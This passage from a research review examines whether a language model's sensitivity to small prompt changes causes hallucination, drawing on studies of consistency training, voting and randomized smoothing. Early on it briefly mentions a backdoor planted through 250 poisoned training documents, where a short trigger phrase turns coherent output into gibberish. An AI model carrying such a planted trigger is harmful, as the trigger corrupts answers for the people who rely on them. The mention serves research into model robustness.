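Bad or unfamiliar data can teach a model to repeat a falsehood, ignore its input, or guess. None of these makes its answers more sensitive to small changes in a prompt.

When a network learns a falsehood from its training data, the resulting error is stable. The network trained on repeated pairs returned the same wrong translations word for word, and a model that has learned a false medical claim can repeat it under any ordinary wording of the question.

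A model that ignores its input is not sensitive enough. The repeated-translations network gave many different sources the same output, and attention to names fell in Dang and colleagues' models. A model that ignored names altogether would give the same answer to "What did Darreus Hsiao study?" and "What did Virgus Hong study?", though the answers should differ. The recurring toxic phrases that Guerreiro and colleagues found in large translation models look like a naturally occurring case of the same fault.

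Guessing can make answers vary, but mostly with the random seed and not with the wording.

The planted trigger is the exception, because those 250 documents did create sensitivity to the input. Adding a short phrase that should not matter turns coherent text into gibberish, but similar phrases had hardly any effect.

Interference might also increase sensitivity in ways that accuracy tests miss. For example, learning about Bergadena might shrink the gap between the logits for Italy and Greece from 3.0 to 0.2 when a model is asked which country Milan is in. The model would still answer correctly, but a small change to the prompt could now make the answer wrong. Kaplan and colleagues counted the facts whose answers had become wrong, but not those whose margins had shrunk. Rewording the questions that the fine-tuned models still answered correctly would show whether many facts were affected this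 way.

All of these results do show sensitivity to the training data, which is a separate matter from sensitivity to the prompt.

### Would clean data be enough

Removing small faults from training data would probably not remove most false answers, which suggests that these faults are not the main cause of hallucination. The bound of Kalai and colleagues assumes error-free training text, yet it implies that a well-calibrated base model will still give false answers about arbitrary facts. Gekhman and colleagues studied fine-tuning, a later stage of training, and found that a model became less accurate even though every fact they added was true.

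The translation results seem to show that clean data prevents hallucination, but they may not apply to questions whose answers are not in the input. The clean network hallucinated on none of the 21 sentences, and each set of wrong pairs produced hallucinations. However, a source sentence contains the information needed to translate it, whereas a question about a stranger's birthday does not contain the answer. A translator trained on correct pairs should therefore rarely invent anything. Better data should help most where the answer is in the input, as in translation or summarising, and where the data contain popular falsehoods. It should help least with obscure facts.

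Cleaning training data could make obscure facts harder to learn. Developers usually clean text by deleting suspect documents, and a document with one false claim may also be the only source for several true ones. Without that document, the model may guess instead of learning the false claim, but it also has to guess at the true ones.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, lists contradictory or noisy training data as one source of hallucination, but does not count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Under that definition, a model that repeats a medical falsehood planted in its training data is not hallucinating, so removing such falsehoods would not lower its hallucination rate. Under the broader definition, the same answer is a hallucination, and removing the falsehoods might prevent it.

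Tracing false answers back to the training text would show how many come from faults in it. *HALoGEN* (2025) tried to do this for a large set of hallucinations from 14 models. It separates hallucinations in which the model misremembered a fact that was correct in its training data, those in which the data were wrong, and those the model made up. Researchers can search some public collections of training text for a false claim, but many developers do not release their data, so outsiders cannot check whether a falsehood from one of their models was in the data or the model made it up.

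## Whether reducing sensitivity reduces hallucination

Researchers can change what a model learns by altering its training data, then count its false answers. They can also reduce the model's sensitivity directly. If sensitivity causes hallucination, a less sensitive model should give fewer false answers. The experiment has to measure accuracy separately from consistency, because a model can become more consistent by repeating the same mistakes.

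### Two ways to stabilise a classifier

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a network's average error small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after the worst allowed change to each example. In symbols, it chooses the weights w to minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error(f(x + δ; w), y).

At each step, software searches for the changes δ that most increase the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, measured against the correct labels y. It must repeat the search each time because the new weights have new weak points.

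The earlier example with two measurements shows why adversarial training reduces accuracy. It would lead a network to use the coarser measurement, which withstands attack but correctly classifies 14 percentage points fewer of the unaltered images. Real networks lose less accuracy, such as the 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points that *VanillaBench* reports for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee robustness, since a better search may still find a damaging change.

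Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee. Software makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and outputs the label that the network gives most often. Let p be the share of noisy copies that get this label. If p is more than half, no change to the image shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. R is called the certified radius. The formula is the one that Ford and colleagues used for the distance to the nearest error, with 1 − p as the error rate. For a given p, a small change does the most damage to the vote when the network's decision boundary is flat, so the distance to a flat boundary is a safe limit for any boundary.

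If σ is 0.25 and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each number by about 1% of the brightness range. If only 60% of the copies get the label, R falls to 0.06. A larger σ increases R only if the network still recognises the noisier copies, and smoothing loses accuracy when it doesn't. Even the network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise mislabelled more than a fifth of new noisy images. Voting can correct some of these mistakes, but not when the network mislabels most copies of an image.

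Randomized smoothing guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. If the network labels 99% of the noisy copies of a dog "cat", smoothing certifies "cat" within a radius of 0.58, just as it would certify "dog" if 99% were labeled "dog". Adversarial training, by contrast, uses the correct labels. Similarly, some methods for language models reward correct answers, while others reward only agreement between answers.

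### Training for the same answer under every wording

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes Con-RAG, a training method for models that answer from retrieved documents. Software rewrites each question in six ways, and the model writes four answers to each version. Training rewards an answer for sharing words with answers to the other versions, which makes such answers more likely. For questions with short answers, the researchers added a reward for matching the correct answer.

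The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after training. Consistency is the share of answer pairs that another language model classified as containing the same information, where the two answers in each pair respond to different wordings of the same question.

| Test | Trained on correct answers? | Consistency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yes | 77.8 → 91.3 | 56 → 77 |
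| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | Yes | 48.2 → 72.3 | 8 → 23 |
| ELI5 (requests for simple explanations) | No | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74 → 78 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | No | 53.2 → 59.3 | 61 → 59 |

Accuracy rose a lot only where training also rewarded correct answers. Without that reward, it rose by four points on one test and fell by two on the other. Most of these accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests the tests had about 100 questions each. With so few questions, changes of two or four points could be due to chance.

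A separate comparison on TriviaQA used a smaller Qwen model. Rewarding only agreement gave 79.0% consistency and 51.5% accuracy, rewarding only correct answers gave 75.0% and 54.0%, and rewarding both gave 81.8% and 60.0%. Rewarding agreement therefore helped when the model was also rewarded for correct answers. The researchers suggest that training on many wordings works like having more data.

After such training, a model can still give the same false answer to different wordings of a question. On MuSiQue, when the researchers gave the model the same documents for every wording, the share of pairs of wordings that got matching answers rose from 69.7% to 92.7%. The model was right on 23% of questions, so it must have been repeating most of its false answers.

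A model rewarded only for agreeing with itself could also get a perfect score by answering "it depends" to everything. For the tests without correct answers, the researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models on their own majority answers. They put each question into 4 to 15 templates and trained the model to give the answer it had given under more than half of them every time. They skipped questions without a majority and never used the correct answers. The method also pulls the model's predictions on the versions where it is less confident towards its predictions on those where it is most confident. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. Agreement is the chance that two templates lead to the same answer, and F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against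 misses.

| Test | Agreement (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (choosing the end of a story) | 80.7 → 96.1 | 65.0 → 94.2 |
| WinoGrande (working out whom or what a sentence refers to) | 80.9 → 98.9 | 52.2 → 66.8 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | 59.5 → 65.1 | 35.4 → 29.8 |
| Average change over 11 tests | +14.2 points | +8.0 points |

This is the best evidence that reducing sensitivity can reduce errors, because no information about the right answers entered the training. The training helps when the model's most common answer is usually right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under nine of 15 templates. Training on the majority answer can make it right under all 15. If it is right under six and gives the same wrong answer under the other nine, the same training can make it wrong under all 15. Overall accuracy rises only if the training corrects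 more answers than it makes wrong.

In a Qwen model of similar size, Hejabi and colleagues found that accuracy did not improve on the tests where the model's majority answers were least reliable, including WiC, but agreement rose slightly. On WinoGrande, the trained Llama model rarely changed its answer, yet its F1 was only 66.8%, so nearly all of its remaining errors were stable. All 11 tests ask the model to choose from a short list of answers, so they provide little evidence about invented names and dates.

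Consistency can also improve while accuracy stays the same. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) compares two ways of fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat, with people grading the answers. Fine-tuning designed for consistency gave about the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning, but more pairs of rewordings in which both answers were correct. If a is the average accuracy and r is the share of pairs with two correct answers, the share with two wrong answers is

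1 − 2a + r.

If accuracy stays at 50% and r rises from 33% to 40%, the share of pairs with two wrong answers also rises from 33% to 40%. Whenever r rises and accuracy is unchanged, correct and false answers become more stable by the same amount.

*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest counterpart to training an image classifier on noise. The method adds Gaussian noise to some of a model's hidden states during fine-tuning and penalises the model when two noisy runs give different predictions. The paper reports fewer hallucinations, but the evidence is weak. Grok 3, a model from xAI, wrote the fine-tuning data and judged the answers to 208 test prompts in 17 categories. Mistral 7B's score rose from 93.3% to 100% on causes of disease and from 81.2% to 88.2% on scientific discoveries,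 but fell below the original model's on animals and the subjects of paintings. With about 12 prompts per category, one prompt can move a score by eight points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Mistral scored 30.0% after fine-tuning without noise and between 29.0% and 30.3% with it. The main results don't show whether answers became more consistent when prompts were reworded, so they can't link any improvement to stability.

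### Voting over several answers

Voting doesn't change the model's weights. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the usual version, in which a model writes many chains of reasoning for one question and the most common final answer is chosen. With 40 chains, Google's PaLM improved from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Voting works well on arithmetic because correct chains all end at the same number, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

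*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows that the accuracy of voting depends heavily on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. If 8 of 20 responses to a question are right, a vote among nine drawn at random is right 20.5% of the time when the 12 wrong responses all agree and 97.8% of the time when they all differ. A single response drawn at random would be right 40% of the time in both cases.

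In the same example, if the wrong responses all agree, two single responses match 52% of the time and two votes match 67% of the time. If the wrong responses all differ, the figures are 19% and 96%. Voting makes the answer more consistent in both cases, but it halves the accuracy in the first case and more than doubles it in the second.

Both effects occur on difficult questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested votes among 64 samples on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA. Compared with a single sample, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average still rose because accuracy on a few questions increased by as much as 66 or 70 points.

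Agreement among the samples poorly predicted which questions would benefit. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did better on the questions where its samples agreed least.

Bahuguna later compared the probability of each answer letter Qwen chose with that of the next most likely letter. Even when a sample's answer differed from the most common one, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as likely as the next. The samples must therefore have diverged earlier, in the reasoning, and by the time each one reached its answer, the probabilities were too far apart for a small change to alter the choice. This result covers one model, and Bahuguna added it after peer review.

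Voting can also improve factual recall. In *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026) separated the MMLU subjects that depend mainly on recall from those that depend on reasoning, and found that voting consistently improved accuracy on both. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives a gain of 2.48 points on the recall subjects with 20 samples. This is consistent with models having learned some facts that they retrieve unreliably, but the gain is much smaller than the one on arithmetic.

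### A compressed model that agrees with itself

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, make the strongest claim that stability cures hallucination. They define hallucination as instability under rewording, so they treat a false answer that a model gives consistently as a sign of bias or missing knowledge, not as a hallucination.

To measure stability, they reworded each prompt several times, took the greedy answer to each version and calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one. They removed weights in stages from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 600 million weights, and at each stage trained what remained to imitate a larger model. Stability rose from 23.8% in the original model to 55.9% after they had removed 32% of its weights.

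If hallucination is defined as disagreement between rewordings, anything that increases agreement automatically reduces hallucination, so an experiment can't test whether it does. The tetracycline answer to the Lyme question and the Rosa Parks example would then not count as hallucinations.

The compressed model was more stable than the original on 50 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with ten rewordings of each (0.316 compared with 0.296), but less stable on 50 factual questions (0.232 compared with 0.440). Flouro and Chadwick describe the factual answers as "stable but wrong", although those answers had become less stable by the paper's own measure.

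One question, which asked for the largest planet, does fit their description. The original model's answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and no answer made up more than 20% of the total. The compressed model answered "the largest planet is the sun" 60% of the time. By their definition, the compressed model hallucinates less on this question. Flouro and Chadwick warn against optimising stability without also measuring accuracy, but their main results include no accuracy figures.

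The cause of the rise to 55.9% is also unclear. Most of it came in the first stage, when they had removed only 15% of the weights but stability had already reached 51.8%. Each stage included further training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shrinking the network from the effect of training it to imitate a better one. Some of the original model's disagreement was between answer formats, so a model that learns to use one format will score higher even if its factual answers don't change. Flouro and Chadwick developed the method at SparseTech, which has a patent pending, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

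### Answers that repeat exactly

Engineers can make a model give the same output every time it runs the same prompt by fixing the random seed and the order in which the hardware adds numbers, but this does not change the model's probabilities.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving a false answer to each of 1,000 questions. With a new seed for each run, it gives about 200 false answers per run, but not to the same 200 questions. With a fixed seed, it also gives about 200, and they are the same on every run. Greedy decoding can change the number. For example, if the model gives the correct one-word answer a probability of 40%, greedy decoding always picks it when every wrong answer is less probable, but never picks it when a wrong answer has a probability of 60%.

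Flouro and Chadwick used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling cannot explain either the disagreement between rewordings or the answer about the sun. Repeatable output is useful for debugging software and checking published results, but it also hides a warning sign. When a system gives two different dates for the same question, the user learns that at least one is wrong. A repeatable system gives the same date both times, so detecting the uncertainty requires different seeds or different wordings.

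### Are models that hallucinate less also less sensitive?

If sensitivity causes most hallucination, models that give fewer false answers should also be less sensitive to small changes in their prompts.

Abstention is a direct way to reduce false answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to output "I don't know" for unfamiliar facts. It answered about 23% of test questions falsely, compared with about 57% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 43% to 37%. The training did not reward stability, and Gekhman and colleagues did not measure whether the model's answers became more or less sensitive to wording.

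Small input changes can also alter whether a model declines to answer. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested six methods for judging whether a model knows an answer, which a developer could use to decide when it should decline. They repeated each judgement after adding spaces, introducing typos or shuffling the answer options. One method asks the model to state its confidence and declines the question if that confidence is below a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, shuffling the options left the decision unchanged on 74% of questions. But only 20% of the questions declined under at least one order were declined under both. On a test of 1,000 questions, these figures imply that about 325 would be declined under at least one order and about 65 under both.

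These methods work from outside the model, so the result may not carry over to a model trained to decline. But it shows that a system can avoid some false answers by abstaining while its choice of which questions to decline remains very sensitive to small input changes. A model that always declined would give no false answers and never change its response, so a useful comparison also has to count correct answers.

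Larger models usually give fewer false answers and are often less sensitive, but the relationship is loose. Romanou and colleagues averaged the accuracy lost under their four types of prompt change. The loss fell from 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 5.7 for the 70B version, but in the Qwen 3 family it was 4.6 points for the model with 4 billion weights, 6.6 for 8 billion and 3.6 for 32 billion. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least, at 2.6 points, but GPT-5 lost 5.1, more than the largest Qwen model, even though the commercial models were more accurate on average. Zhao and colleagues found that some of their methods gave less consistent judgements on a 70B Llama model than on versions with 1 or 3 billion weights.

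When the two do improve together, greater knowledge could be the cause. A model that has learned a fact well gives the right answer a wide margin, so its answer is both correct and hard to change. Google researchers have tried to measure how much of the improvement comes from knowledge by sorting factual errors according to whether the model has stored the fact. In their article *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) report that the most advanced models have stored nearly all the facts tested but still fail to recall many of them. The paper behind the article, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reports that larger models differ mainly in having fewer missing facts, and that letting a model reason before it answers recovers some facts it would otherwise fail to recall.

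Reducing sensitivity could most plausibly fix errors in which a model fails to recall a fact it has stored. Reasoning seems to help mostly in ways other than reducing sensitivity. In the *Brittlebench* tests, step-by-step reasoning corrected about 2.4 times as many of Claude Opus 4.5's answers as it spoiled, but the model remained almost as sensitive to small changes in the prompt as it was without reasoning.
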